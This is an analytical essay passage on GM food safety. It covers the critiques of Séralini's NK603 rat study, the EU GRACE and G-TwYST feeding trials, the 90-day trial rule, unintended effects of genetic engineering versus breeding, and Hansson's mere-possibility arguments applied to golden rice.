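Other scientists objected mainly to the choice of rats and the size of the groups. Female Sprague–Dawley rats very often get mammary tumours on any diet, so Steinberg and colleagues consider them unsuitable for showing that a food causes such tumours.

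The single control group was perhaps an even bigger weakness. Only two of the ten female controls died early. If 40% of these rats would have died by that age whatever they ate, a group of ten would have about a 17% chance of two or fewer deaths. All nine treated groups of females were compared with the same ten rats, so if those ten happened to be lucky, every treated group would look worse, and one chance result would look like nine separate pieces of evidence against the maize and the weedkiller.

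The journal, *Food and Chemical Toxicology*, retracted the paper in late 2013. Its editor had found no sign of fraud but judged the results inconclusive. *Environmental Sciences Europe* republished the study in 2014.

Séralini's team defended the design in that version, *Republished study*. They had modelled it on Monsanto's 90-day trial of NK603, which had found differences in liver and kidney measurements that the company considered meaningless. They wanted to know whether the differences would turn into disease if the rats lived longer. Since earlier research had not pointed to cancer, they saw no reason to follow the protocol for cancer studies, which requires 50 rats per group.

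This explanation for the small groups is reasonable. It also points to a double standard, since a trial too small to show that a food is harmful is usually too small to show that it is safe. But it does not justify the claim about tumours. The team had not planned a cancer study, and once they found tumours in a strain that gets so many, they needed a larger trial to know whether the maize had contributed.

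### What the later trials found

The European Union paid for two large projects. GRACE tested MON810, a Bt maize that farmers grow in Spain, and G-TwYST tested NK603, partly in response to Séralini's study. The group sizes for GRACE's 90-day trials come from *Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences*. Both projects used Wistar Han rats, which get fewer tumours in most organs than the Sprague–Dawley strain.

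| Project and length | Rats of each sex per group | GM maize in the feed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, two 90-day trials | 16 | 11% or 33% | Many scattered differences |
| GRACE, two 90-day pilot trials | 10 | 11% or 33% | The earlier differences did not recur |
| GRACE, one year | 20 | 11% or 33% | 21 differences in 609 comparisons |
| G-TwYST, 90 days | 16 | 11% or 33% | Lower oestrogen in all GM-fed females |
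| G-TwYST, 90 days | 16 | Up to 50% | No harm found |
| G-TwYST, two years | 50 | 11% or 33% | More deaths in one group of males |

The researchers concluded in every case that the GM maize had done no harm. The French project GMO90+ reached the same conclusion after feeding Wistar rats both kinds of maize, again at up to 33% of the diet, for three and six months. According to EFSA's *The scientific rationale behind 90-day feeding trial requests* (2019), a set of slides for national experts, the project's researchers also looked at gene activity in the liver and kidneys. They found that the variety of maize and where it grew made a difference, but saw no sign of a health effect from genetic modification.

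*Ninety-day oral toxicity studies on two genetically modified maize MON810 varieties* (Zeljenková, Ambrušová and colleagues, 2014) reported GRACE's first two trials. Critics soon accused the project of dismissing the differences it had found, pointing to less protein in the blood, a lighter pancreas and higher blood sugar in some GM-fed rats. *Response to a report and press release by Bauer-Panskus and Then* (Steinberg, 2014) answered one such criticism, from the German organisation Testbiotech.

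The one-year trial answered the critics better than a letter could. They had already named specific effects, so Zeljenková and colleagues could test for those effects directly in new rats. The researchers found no drop in blood protein, no lighter pancreas and no rise in blood sugar. The test was imperfect, because at three months they took blood from only ten rats of each sex per group, compared with 16 in the original trials. But they tested every surviving rat at twelve months.

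In the new trial, males on the 33% GM diet also weighed less than the controls at the end, averaging 550 grams against 594, but this gap of about 7% was not statistically significant. In one of the earlier trials, rats on a conventional variety had been 4% to 4.5% lighter than the controls after 90 days. This makes it more likely, but does not prove, that the gap reflects ordinary variation between maize varieties. *Expression profiling of key pathways in rat liver*, a study by other researchers of rats from the one-year trial, found altered activity in some stress-response genes in males. The researchers could not attribute this to the added gene, and the females showed no matching change.

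In G-TwYST's first 90-day trial, all four groups of females that ate NK603 had less of the hormone oestradiol in their blood than the controls. Steinberg and colleagues considered this harmless because the tissues that respond to the hormone looked normal. The agreement among the four groups is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they were all compared with the same control group, as in Séralini's study. If the controls had unusually high oestradiol, all four groups would look low. Repeating the trial with new rats would be more convincing than reasoning from this one result.

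The deaths in the two-year trial are the most worrying result. Of the 50 males that ate the most Roundup-treated NK603, 27 died early, compared with 18 of the 50 controls. Steinberg and colleagues reported the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.03) and attributed it to body weight, because the males in this group had grown heavier and overfed rats tend to die younger, often from pituitary tumours. These tumours killed 17 males in this group and 12 controls, although about the same number of males in each group had them.

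That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why these rats were heavier when they had eaten about as much as the others. Chance seems a better explanation. There were eight comparisons of death rates (four GM diets and two sexes), so there was roughly a one in five chance that at least one would come out this extreme. Fewer females died on the same diet (17) than in the control group (24). Across both sexes, 44 out of 100 rats on that diet died early, compared with 42 out of 100 controls. An effect on males alone would not show up in that total, but there is little other evidence for one. Of the males that ate the same amount of unsprayed NK603, 17 died.

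The trial did not support Séralini's claim about the maize. The pathologist counted 22 mammary tumours in the female controls, 25 in those on the 33% NK603 diet and 19 in those on the 33% Roundup-treated diet. Séralini's team had suggested that GM-fed rats got more tumours because NK603 contained less caffeic and ferulic acid, two plant substances that might protect against cancer. In the G-TwYST diets, levels of these acids were similar with and without GM maize.

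G-TwYST did not test everything in Séralini's original study, in which some rats also drank water containing Roundup. Its sprayed maize contained hardly any glyphosate, the weedkiller's active ingredient. The finished feed also had only low traces, and the control feed had some too. At the project's final conference, critics argued that the maize should have received much more weedkiller. The researchers answered that this would have gone against good farming practice. That answer is fair for a trial of maize grown as farmers are supposed to grow it, but the trial therefore provides little evidence about maize from farmers who spray more.

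### Does a clean result make the next trial pointless?

GRACE's researchers concluded that untargeted feeding trials are not worth requiring. They wrote in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* that such trials can produce "randomly generated significant differences" that do not help assess risk. They would feed GM food to animals only if an earlier step, such as the chemical comparison, had raised a concern, because researchers could then design the trial to test it. They also measured the activity of more than 25,000 genes in rats' intestines, but found no unintended effects and nothing that suggested a hypothesis to test.

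*Animal Feeding Studies for GMO Risk Assessment* (2018), a joint policy brief from G-TwYST and GRACE, went further and called for an end to compulsory untargeted trials. One reason it gave was the number of animals used, which was 1,160 rats in G-TwYST alone.

The conclusion may well be right, but the clean results are weak support for it. None of the rats ate maize known to be harmful, so the trials could not show how often this kind of test misses harm. If NK603 and MON810 are safe, a good test and a useless one would both have found no harm. The calculations about group size support the conclusion much better, because they show that even a well-run trial will miss any harm that is not large or common.

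### The 90-day rule

The question had legal consequences because, since 2013, EU Regulation No 503/2013 has required companies to include a 90-day rat trial of the whole food in applications for new GM crops, even when nothing else suggests a problem. The regulation also records doubts about the need for these trials and states that the requirement should be reviewed in light of GRACE's results.

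GRACE reported in 2015, and the European Commission's review was due by 30 June 2016. In a later statement in The Parliament Magazine, the industry association EuropaBio complained that, as far as it knew, the Commission had still not published the review. It argued that the trials delayed imports and killed animals without making food safer. EuropaBio represents companies that have to pay for the trials, but on the scientific point it agreed with the EU-funded researchers.

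Most national experts agreed. When EFSA consulted its network in 2019, representatives from 20 European countries said a 90-day trial makes sense only when there is a clear hypothesis to test. Those from five countries disagreed, and the answers from six were unclear.

The dissenters gave two main reasons. One was that a trial of one GM crop cannot show what would happen with another, which is a good objection to treating the GRACE results as final. The other was that chemists measure only a limited number of substances when they compare a GM plant with its parent, so a feeding trial might reveal a change that they missed. This is correct in principle, but the change would have to be large enough to show up in a few dozen rats at an ordinary dietary dose. Such a change could happen, so the rule is not completely useless, but it is poor protection against the slow or rare harms that people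 usually have in mind when they demand it.

EFSA was still applying the rule after the results came out from G-TwYST, the research that was supposed to decide the rule's future. *Assessment of genetically modified maize 1507 × MIR162 × MON810 × NK603* reports that EFSA asked the applicant for more details of tissue examinations from an older MON810 trial, so that the trial would meet the 2013 requirements. EFSA also wanted further confirmation that rats can tolerate a diet of 50% maize, which would at least allow somewhat higher doses.

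In June 2026, the EU adopted a separate law on plants from newer techniques such as gene editing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) sets its own authorisation rules for one category of these plants. Older kinds of GM crop remain under the general GM food law, under which the Commission renewed on 29 June 2026 the authorisation of a maize that combines NK603 with another GM trait, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026).

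### Why not test GM food on people?

Since rats are an imperfect substitute for people, critics often ask why developers do not run human trials, as drug companies do. In *Why aren't GMOs tested on humans?*, Katiraee (2016) answers that a drug is supposed to change the body, so researchers need to find out whether it does and what else it changes, while most GM crops are supposed to affect people the same way ordinary crops do. Katiraee makes an exception for crops meant to improve health, such as rice with added vitamin A, and says researchers should test these crops on people to see if they work.

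Katiraee also argues that nobody could design a good trial without a suspected mechanism of harm. To test Bt maize, researchers would have to decide how much people should eat and for how long, and whether to include children and pregnant women. They would have to keep all other Bt maize out of the participants' diets, and perhaps milk from cows that had eaten it. Because soil and weather affect a crop's composition, all the maize should come from one place, so each participant would need a freezer big enough for a year's supply. If Monsanto paid for the trial, few critics would trust the result.

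A reader, John C. "Buck" Field, replied in the comments that scientists have never needed to know a mechanism to look for an effect. They studied inheritance for decades when "gene" was just a name for something unknown. Field also pointed out that carmakers must crash-test new models, although nobody has evidence that a particular model is dangerous and cars are not designed to change the human body either.

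Field is right that researchers could detect harm without knowing its mechanism, by counting how many people in each group fell ill or died. But the comparison with cars is weaker than it looks. A crash test targets a harm near the top of any list of risks from cars, and engineers already know how crashes injure people and what to measure.

The number of people needed for a trial is a more serious obstacle than the lack of a mechanism. Suppose one person in 100 develops a disease each year and the new maize doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this in a year, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group. That would be expensive but possible, since drug companies run trials of that size. For a disease that affects one in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 in each group, all keeping to a prescribed diet. A one-year trial would also miss slow diseases, however many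 people took part. Monitoring consumers after a food goes on sale can cover more people for longer, but with much less control over what they eat.

Katiraee replied to Field that GM crops already go through extensive testing, including on animals, and that the post was only about adding human trials. Katiraee also argued that a crop's risk should not be judged by how it was created. Nobody runs human trials on seedless watermelons, or on passion fruit when it arrives in a country where nobody has eaten it. If GM crops are no more likely than these fruits to contain something unexpected, demanding human trials for GM crops alone is hard to justify.

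## Does genetic engineering bring more surprises than ordinary breeding?

Nobody could answer this question when the FDA wrote its policy on GM food in 1992. Pelletier points out that the agency knew genetic engineering could cause unintended changes in a plant, but not whether it caused more of them than traditional breeding. The answer matters because any food may have harms that nobody has listed. They are a reason to treat GM food differently only if they are likelier or worse there. (Some critics argue that they would be worse because engineered plants can spread, which is a separate argument.)

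Most governments regulate genetically engineered crops as if they bring more surprises than conventionally bred ones. In a 2015 blog post, the ethicist Chris MacDonald complained that a scientist who deletes one gene from an apple needs a scientific assessment before selling it, while a breeder who crosses an apple with a plum, scrambling any number of genes, needs none. One reader, who supported GM crops, asked why people should worry about one known gene and ignore ten thousand unknown ones. Another, a critic, replied that breeders cross GM plants too, so the count for those plants should be ten thousand plus one to three. The critic also doubted that the number of genes had much to do with risk. That seems right, since one gene for a poison matters more than thousands of harmless ones. Comparing how each method goes wrong is more useful than counting genes.

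### How unintended effects arise

A new gene can damage the DNA where it lands. If it lands inside one of the plant's own genes, it may switch that gene off, and the cell often adds stray DNA letters at the join. Ladics, Bartholomaeus and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic basis and detection of unintended effects in genetically modified crop plants*, report that about half of insertions made with *Agrobacterium* have fewer than eight stray letters, while most of the others have 8 to 100. Similar damage also happens without genetic engineering. Plants contain transposons, stretches of DNA that can insert themselves in new places, and in some rice they make as many as 50 new insertions per plant each generation. Every soybean plant also has about seven new single-letter mutations. Five of the paper's nineteen authors worked for companies that sell GM seed, but these rates come from general research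 on plant genetics.

Engineers usually have to grow the altered plant from cells in a laboratory dish, and this tissue culture causes mutations of its own. Ladics and colleagues describe barley plants that yielded between 15% and 84% less than they should have. The plants were descended from GM plants but had not inherited the new gene, so the gene could not have caused the loss.

Breeders can remove most of these mutations by repeatedly crossing the GM plant with a normal variety and keeping the offspring that have the new gene. In one group of barley lines, a single cross of this kind reduced the average yield loss from 31% to 6%. Each cross halves, on average, the share of DNA that comes from the original GM plant, so after seven crosses the share is

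(1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8%

Crossing gets rid of mutations scattered around the genome but not of damage at the insertion, because the DNA right next to the new gene tends to stay with it. Developers have to find that damage by sequencing. Crossing also works badly for potatoes and apples, which growers propagate from tubers or cuttings because crossing would break up the variety.

Crossing cannot remove the side effects of the new protein, because the plant needs that protein for the new trait. Some GM crops contain an enzyme called BAR, which disables the weedkiller glufosinate by attaching a small chemical group to it. About two decades after farmers began growing such crops, researchers found that BAR also attaches this group to two of the plant's own amino acids, including tryptophan. Bedair and Glenn (2020), in *Evaluation of the use of untargeted metabolomics in the safety assessment*,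 reply that this was predictable from the way BAR works. GM soybeans had about two and a half times as much altered tryptophan as ordinary ones, but normal tryptophan was still roughly ten thousand times more abundant. Bedair and Glenn both worked for Bayer, which sells GM seed. The tiny amounts are reassuring, but the long delay in reporting such a predictable effect is less so.

Side effects are more likely when engineers deliberately change a plant's chemistry. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) describes an attempt to reduce the two main natural poisons in potatoes. Blocking production of one usually increased the other, and blocking both increased two less toxic substances instead. By contrast, the insecticidal protein in Bt maize is not an enzyme, so biologists expect it to have little effect on the rest of the plant's chemistry.

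Ordinary crosses can also produce new substances, because they combine thousands of genes that may never have worked together in one plant. According to the National Research Council's *Safety of Genetically Engineered Foods* (2004), hybrids of the common potato and a wild relative contained a toxin called demissidine, which neither parent produces. Ladics and colleagues write that, in a century of breeding, nobody has seen a plant develop the machinery for a new poison from scratch. The hybrid potatoes probably made demissidine with machinery they inherited, because an enzyme from one parent could work on a substance from the other. A gene that an engineer adds could have the same effect.

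Breeders can unknowingly select for poisons, because the healthiest-looking plants may be the most toxic. Celery, for example, contains psoralens, which deter insects but also make human skin sensitive to sunlight. Workers who harvested or packed celery high in psoralens have sometimes developed severe rashes. Conventional breeders often start with about 2,000 sister plants and discard 99% of them, while the developers of GM papaya and GM flax started with only about 30. Starting with more plants gives breeders more chances to avoid weak ones, but it does not help them avoid a toxin that makes the plant stronger.

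### How the National Academies ranked the methods

The 2004 report tried to compare the methods directly. Three US agencies had asked the National Academies, to which the Research Council belonged, how likely each method was to change a food's composition by accident. The committee put selection from a uniform population of plants at the low end of its scale, mutation breeding at the high end, and genetic engineering in between. Among genetic engineering methods, it considered the gene gun, which shoots DNA-coated particles into cells, more disruptive than *Agrobacterium* because the gun more often leaves multiple or broken copies of the new DNA.

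The chart showing this ranking became popular with people on both sides, but it contains no measured rates. A supporter of GM crops who commented on MacDonald's post had stopped using it in presentations because they considered its horizontal axis guesswork. That is a little harsh, since the rankings were the judgements of experts who had reviewed the evidence, but the chart can't show that one method causes twice as many surprises as another.

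The committee also warned that a method's position on the scale reflects only the chance of an unintended change, not the risk of harm. Mutation breeding ranked highest and has produced thousands of varieties, yet the committee knew of none withdrawn from sale because of an unexpected harm. This record is good evidence against obvious poisons but poor evidence against slow or subtle harms, because breeders rarely test conventional varieties for toxicity.

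In their joint report, the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council concluded that it was scientifically unjustified to choose which foods to assess based solely on how breeders had made them. They wanted regulators to look at the food itself and pay more attention if it contained a new substance or an unusual amount of a familiar one. This policy would probably mean more tests for some conventional crops and fewer for some GM ones.

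### What the 2016 committee could not exclude

Twelve years later, another committee of the National Academies had much more evidence, because Americans had been eating GM food for two decades. It found no differences suggesting that the GM foods on the market posed a higher health risk than their conventional counterparts. The committee relied on chemical comparisons, animal trials, records of farm animals and trends in human disease.

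The livestock records cover 1983 to 2011, when American farmers switched from feed with no GM crops to feed made mostly from them. The animals' health and the efficiency with which they turned feed into body weight improved at a steady rate throughout, probably because of better farming. The records cover enough animals to be useful for detecting common harms, but farmers slaughter most livestock young, so they contain little about diseases of old age.

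To look for effects in people, the committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where people eat much less GM food. It found no sign that trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism or food allergies had diverged after GM foods arrived in the 1990s. Coeliac disease, for instance, appears to have increased about as much in Britain as in America.

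This comparison is a crude untargeted test, because it could detect harm from any cause, listed or not. But diet, medicine and diagnosis also differ between the continents and change over time. If GM food had doubled the rate of a common cancer, the trends would probably have shown it, but a 2% increase would have been hidden by the other changes. The committee acknowledged that the data had several sources of bias.

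The committee also acknowledged that any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects, good or bad, that careful study does not detect, and that some effects may take time to develop. It declined to generalise about GM crops because nearly all the evidence concerned two traits, insect resistance and herbicide tolerance, in maize, soybean and cotton. Its finding is therefore good evidence about those crops but much weaker evidence about a future plant with a redesigned metabolism. The committee expected newer methods to cause fewer accidents during insertion, but thought major changes to a plant's chemistry would make its safety harder to judge.

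The campaign group Food & Water Watch accused the Academies of taking money from biotechnology firms and choosing scientists who favoured GM crops. HealthDay's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* (2016) lists the sponsors of the 2016 report as two science foundations, the New Venture Fund, the US Department of Agriculture and the Academies themselves. This answers the complaint about money for that report, but not the one about the choice of scientists.

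### Counting the differences

When developers measure the composition of a GM crop, they usually find some differences from the non-GM crop they compare it with. Dow AgroSciences, for example, reported on 62 components of a soybean that tolerates several weedkillers. Sixteen differed significantly, including protein, calcium, folic acid and several fatty acids, whereas about three would be expected to differ by chance alone.

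Sixteen is too many to dismiss as chance, although some of the measurements depend on others. For example, Dow calculated carbohydrates by subtracting the other main components from the total, so a change in protein also changes the carbohydrate figure. The soybean probably differed slightly from its comparator. Dow argued that this did not matter because the differences were small and the values were within the range for other soybeans. That argument is reasonable for calcium or folic acid, but it does not cover substances outside the 62.

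Researchers can look further with profiling, an untargeted test that measures hundreds or thousands of proteins or other molecules at once. *Proteomic evaluation of genetically modified crops* (Gong and Wang, 2013) collected studies of proteins. Gong and Wang were plant scientists who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences rather than for a seed company.

| GM plant compared with a non-GM one | Tissue | Proteins that differed |
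|---|---|---|
| MON810 maize, one pair of varieties | Seeds | 6 |
| MON810 maize, another pair | Seeds | 43 in one study, a few in another |
| MON810 maize, four pairs | Leaves | 7, 5, 0 and 0 |
| Herbicide-tolerant soybean, one pair | Seeds | 10 in one study, 4 in another |
| Rice that makes a human protein | Seeds | 103 |

The counts depend heavily on how researchers grow the plants and what they count as a difference. Gong and Wang think one maize pair gave such different results because one team used plants from a field and the other from a growth chamber. The two soybean studies used the same varieties, but only one protein appeared on both lists of differences. One team counted every protein whose level differed by a factor of at least 1.8, while the other accepted a smaller factor but also required statistical significance. The rice study used a more sensitive method than most, so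 its 103 differences do not show that this rice was more disturbed than the maize.

A study of tobacco gives a better clue about what causes the differences. It compared three GM lines that made different amounts of the same enzyme. The more enzyme a line made, the more altered proteins it had. This suggests that the new enzyme, rather than the insertion of a gene, caused many of the changes, although three lines are a small sample.

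### Are the differences larger than usual?

The number of differences between a GM plant and the non-GM plant it is compared with means little until we know how much ordinary plants differ from one another. Bedair and Glenn describe a study in which researchers grew 50 conventional maize hybrids at six places in North America. The growing environment affected up to half of the small molecules they measured, while genetic differences between the hybrids affected less than 2%. In another study of 50 hybrids, genetic differences affected 27% of the molecules in the grain, but the environment still usually mattered more. Gong and Wang report that proteins differed more clearly between potato varieties than between GM and non-GM potatoes.

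The 2016 committee reached a similar conclusion. In most of the profiling studies it examined, the differences between GM and non-GM plants were small compared with the variation among conventional varieties. GM maize generally differs from non-GM maize no more than maize grown in one field differs from maize grown in another. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that inserting a gene disrupts the whole plant, because such disruption should produce larger differences.

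Counting the substances that differ between plants gives weaker evidence against a single new poison. Suppose that two ordinary varieties differ in 300 substances, all familiar and harmless at the levels found, while a GM plant differs from its parent only in having a toxin that no maize has contained before. The GM plant has far fewer differences, but it is the only plant that might hurt anybody. To rule out such a toxin, researchers have to check whether any substance is new or outside its normal range, and they cannot do that completely. A plant species may make tens of thousands of small molecules, no single method detects them all, and chemists cannot identify most of the signals they do detect.

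The best-known claim of a large difference concerns NK603, the maize in Séralini's rat study. In 2016, Robin Mesnage and colleagues, including Séralini, reported that its kernels differed from those of the non-GM maize they compared it with in 117 proteins and 91 small molecules. Most strikingly, cadaverine, a foul-smelling substance, was 28 times as abundant in the GM maize. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of maize were not substantially equivalent and that the engineering process had disturbed the plant's metabolism.

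EFSA and other scientists objected that the study could not support this conclusion. According to Bedair and Glenn's summary of the objections, the researchers had not analysed replicated grain samples, had not shown how closely related the two varieties were, and had no data on how much the same substances vary in ordinary maize. The differences might therefore have come from the soil, the weather or the rest of the plants' genes. Bedair and Glenn had an obvious interest in the outcome, since Bayer had taken over Monsanto, the maker of NK603, in 2018. But the objections are good ones, because environment has a large effect on maize.

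The objections show that Mesnage and colleagues had not found the cause of the differences, but not that the cause was harmless or that the differences would disappear in a better study. The obvious test is to grow both kinds of maize side by side in several places, with other varieties for comparison, and see whether cadaverine rises again.

### Why a difference is not yet a hazard

Even if the engineering caused the rise in cadaverine, the maize would not necessarily be dangerous. A 28-fold rise from a very small amount may still leave only a small amount. To show a hazard, researchers would have to work out how much of the substance people would eat, what that dose does to them, and whether cooking or digestion destroys it. Unintended effects can also be beneficial. The first developers of Bt maize wanted to protect the crop from insects, but the maize also often contains less of the poisons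 that moulds produce, because insects chew fewer holes through which mould can enter.

Plants as a whole make more than 200,000 specialised substances, and nobody has studied the toxicity of most of them. When a crop's chemical profile includes an unfamiliar one, researchers often have no basis for calling it harmful or harmless. Ladics and colleagues therefore prefer to start with a specific way a crop might do harm and collect only the data needed to test it. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it cannot reveal a harm that nobody has suggested.

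As a compromise, a research team in the GRACE project built a statistical model from the profiles of potato varieties that people already eat, then checked whether a new variety fell inside the usual range. The one GM potato they tested did. A variety outside the range would need closer examination but would not necessarily be unsafe. Bedair and Glenn object that such a model is of limited use unless it can identify which substances made a plant look unusual. That seems a fair requirement for a safety test, and it applies equally to conventional varieties.

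### Five surprises and how people noticed them

We cannot tell from the known surprises which method causes more of them, because people examine GM products much more closely than conventional ones. The known surprises are more useful as evidence of how surprises are discovered.

The Lenape potato came from conventional breeding and is probably the one the FDA meant when it mentioned a cross with an inedible wild potato. Its breeders described it in 1968 as a promising variety for crisps. In 1970, Zitnak and Johnston published measurements showing that it contained dangerous amounts of solanine, and it left the market. Some people reportedly felt sick after eating it, but there is no record of a large outbreak. Solanine was already a known danger in potatoes, so a routine measurement before the launch would have caught the high levels. Breeders still use Lenape as a parent, and its descendants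 include Atlantic, a common variety for crisps.

A second potato variety, Magnum Bonum, took much longer to cause concern. It dates from nineteenth-century Britain and later became popular in Sweden. People had grown it for about a century when chemical measurements led the Swedish authorities to stop its sale in the 1980s because of its high levels of natural toxins. This case is evidence against treating a long history of use as proof of safety.

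The surprise in GM crops was a piece of a viral gene. The control sequence that engineers attach to a new gene often comes from the cauliflower mosaic virus. The virus has very little spare DNA, so this sequence overlaps with one of the virus's own genes, gene VI. In 2012, about 16 years after farmers began growing GM crops on a large scale, Nancy Podevin of EFSA and the Belgian biologist Patrick du Jardin examined what the overlap might do. Part of gene VI was present in 54 of the 86 GM plant lines approved in the United States.

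Podevin and du Jardin found no important resemblance between the proteins that the fragment might produce and known toxins or allergens, but they thought the longer versions might affect the plant itself if it made a protein from them. When critics publicised the paper in early 2013 as the discovery of a hidden viral gene, EFSA replied that scientists had long known the sequence. People have also eaten the entire virus for generations in infected cabbages and cauliflowers, and nobody has linked it to any illness, which is good evidence that a fragment of it is safe to eat. Still, biologists had known the virus's full DNA sequence since the early 1980s, so regulators could have asked about the overlap before they approved the first crop.

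The US company Recombinetics edited cells from a dairy bull to give them a natural gene variant that prevents horns, then cloned two bulls from them. *Genomic and phenotypic analyses of six offspring of a genome-edited hornless bull* recounts that the company's researchers sequenced the whole genome and reported in 2016 that they had found no off-target changes. In 2019, FDA scientists re-examined the data and found bacterial DNA, including genes for antibiotic resistance, at one of the edited sites. The company's researchers had not looked for this DNA, which came from the plasmid (a ring of bacterial DNA) they had used to deliver the variant.

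The company's data had contained evidence of the plasmid for three years. Researchers usually analyse such data by matching short pieces of DNA to a standard cattle genome, so they can easily overlook pieces from a bacterium, which do not match. The company said it had not expected the plasmid and had not looked for it. The sequencing was untargeted, but the researchers had checked the data only for the kinds of error they expected. Some of the bull's six calves inherited the bacterial DNA, but all six were healthy, and the animals did not enter the food supply.

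Of these surprises, only the L-tryptophan poisonings killed many people. L-tryptophan is an amino acid that Americans took as a supplement, often for sleep. In October 1989, doctors in New Mexico noticed that several patients with severe muscle pain and very high counts of one type of white blood cell had all been taking it. More than 1,500 Americans fell ill with the same condition, and at least 37 died. Investigators traced most of the cases to one Japanese manufacturer, Showa Denko, which made the supplement with genetically engineered bacteria.

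The cause of this outbreak is still disputed, though critics of GM food often blame genetic engineering. Around the end of 1988, Showa Denko started using a new engineered strain of bacteria and, at about the same time, reduced the amount of carbon it used to filter out impurities. Either change could have let a contaminant into the product, and researchers have never established which contaminant made people ill. Some people developed the condition before the company adopted the new strain, which is evidence against blaming that strain alone. Those earlier cases don't rule out genetic engineering, however, because the company had used engineered bacteria before. A few researchers suspect that large doses of tryptophan itself were partly to blame.

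Doctors linked the illness to the supplement within about ten months of the change in production, mainly because the illness was so unusual. If the supplement had caused 1,500 extra heart attacks instead, doctors would not have noticed them among the hundreds of thousands that Americans have every year.

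## When does a mere possibility of harm count against an action?

The L-tryptophan poisonings showed that a new food might make people ill in a way that no tester expected. People disagree about whether this possibility alone is a reason to keep a new food off the market.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this kind of reasoning a mere possibility argument, because it draws a conclusion from the bare fact that an action might have some effect. The negative version runs:

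A can lead to B.
B should not happen.
Therefore, we should not do A.

The argument also has a positive version, in which B is something good and we should therefore do A. Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, where one side warned of self-replicating machines that might replace humanity and the other promised cures for major diseases. Each side readily saw how uncertain the other's predictions were and played down the uncertainty of its own.

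Some arguments from a mere possibility of harm are good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think that it is, but he should still put it down.

Hansson contrasts this with an argument against research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a particular organ. The devices might prove toxic after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. Unlike the visitor with the pistol, who gives up only a joke, patients might lose a cure if the research were stopped.

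The main problem is that anyone can make an unlimited number of such arguments. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. People therefore tend to consider only the possibilities that somebody has pointed out to them, or only those that support what they already think. Hansson's later article *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* adds that the selection is most likely to be biased when one side of a dispute has more money or passion than the other.

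### Two ways to defeat the argument

Hansson proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we ask whether the action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, people might use brain implants to control someone's behaviour, but the same technology might let a paralysed person move again. If the two effects matter equally, they cancel out and we can draw no conclusion. If the good effect matters more, the argument favours the action.

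In the test of alternative causes, we ask whether the harm would be just as plausible without the action. Some people feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. But almost any useful technology might do that, including whatever researchers would work on instead, so the fear was a weak reason to reject nanotechnology in particular. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology, and nobody knew which was more likely to succeed.

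Hansson reasons similarly about the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Studies found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has suggested a plausible mechanism. The vaccine might still cause autism through some unknown mechanism, but so might merry-go-rounds and strawberry ice cream. It is equally possible, in this weak sense, that the vaccine protects children from autism.

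Both tests depend on judging that two effects are equally plausible, and Hansson allows this when we cannot tell which is more plausible. A critic of GM food could reasonably object that an unplanned change to a working machine is more likely to break it than to improve it, and that the same may be true of a crop that people have selected for centuries to be edible. If so, unknown harms are more likely than unknown benefits, and the two do not cancel out. Hansson's rules allow this objection because they forbid relying on bare possibilities when there is evidence about which is more likely, but the critic has to supply that evidence.

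### The five steps, and the marks of a serious case

In 2011, Hansson built the two tests into a five-step procedure:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions, and not only the ones people are already making.
2. Ask scientists to examine them, which may refute some of them or turn them into more specific claims.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are.
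5. Look for a decision that people could still defend in retrospect, however things turn out.

The scientific examination in step 2 can settle a case by itself. In 1969 a scientist warned that a supposed new form of water, called polywater, might convert all the water on Earth and end life. The claim made little chemical sense, and researchers soon found that polywater did not exist. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that its particle collisions might destroy the planet. But Hansson points out that particles from space already strike the Earth with as much energy or more. The collider case also illustrates the test of alternative causes, since such collisions happen whether or not anyone builds a collider.

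For step 4, Hansson uses three marks of a serious case. The first is novelty, because experience is a poor guide to something unprecedented. The second is effects with no clear limit in space or time, because people could not contain a mistake. The third is interference with a complex system in balance, such as an ecosystem, where a small disturbance may have large effects. Polywater would have had all three marks, so they cannot replace the scientific examination. They are more useful for deciding how closely to examine a possibility that scientists have been unable to dismiss.

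Hansson calls the last step hypothetical retrospection. Decision-makers imagine themselves at several points in the future, after things have gone well or badly, and ask whether they could still defend their choice given what they knew when they made it. A decision can pass this test even if it turns out badly. For example, a doctor who gives a patient the best available drug can still defend that choice if the patient has a reaction nobody could have predicted.

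### Golden rice

Golden rice is a good test case because it is meant for people with a serious health problem. White rice contains almost no vitamin A. Children who eat little else can become deficient, which damages their eyes and makes infections such as measles more dangerous. The World Health Organization has estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind from the deficiency every year and that about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. That estimate is old, and the problem has shrunk since. A more recent estimate is that the deficiency caused roughly 100,000 child deaths in 2013.

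Scientists made golden rice by adding a gene from maize and one from a soil bacterium, so that the grain produces beta-carotene, the orange substance in carrots that the body turns into vitamin A. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court later stopped the growing.

Suppose someone argues that farmers should not grow a GM rice because it may cause an illness nobody has thought of. Under the test of alternative effects, we must also ask what good the rice might do. It might have unexpected benefits, as Bt maize did when it turned out to contain less mould poison, but we do not need to speculate about those because there is evidence for the rice's intended benefit.

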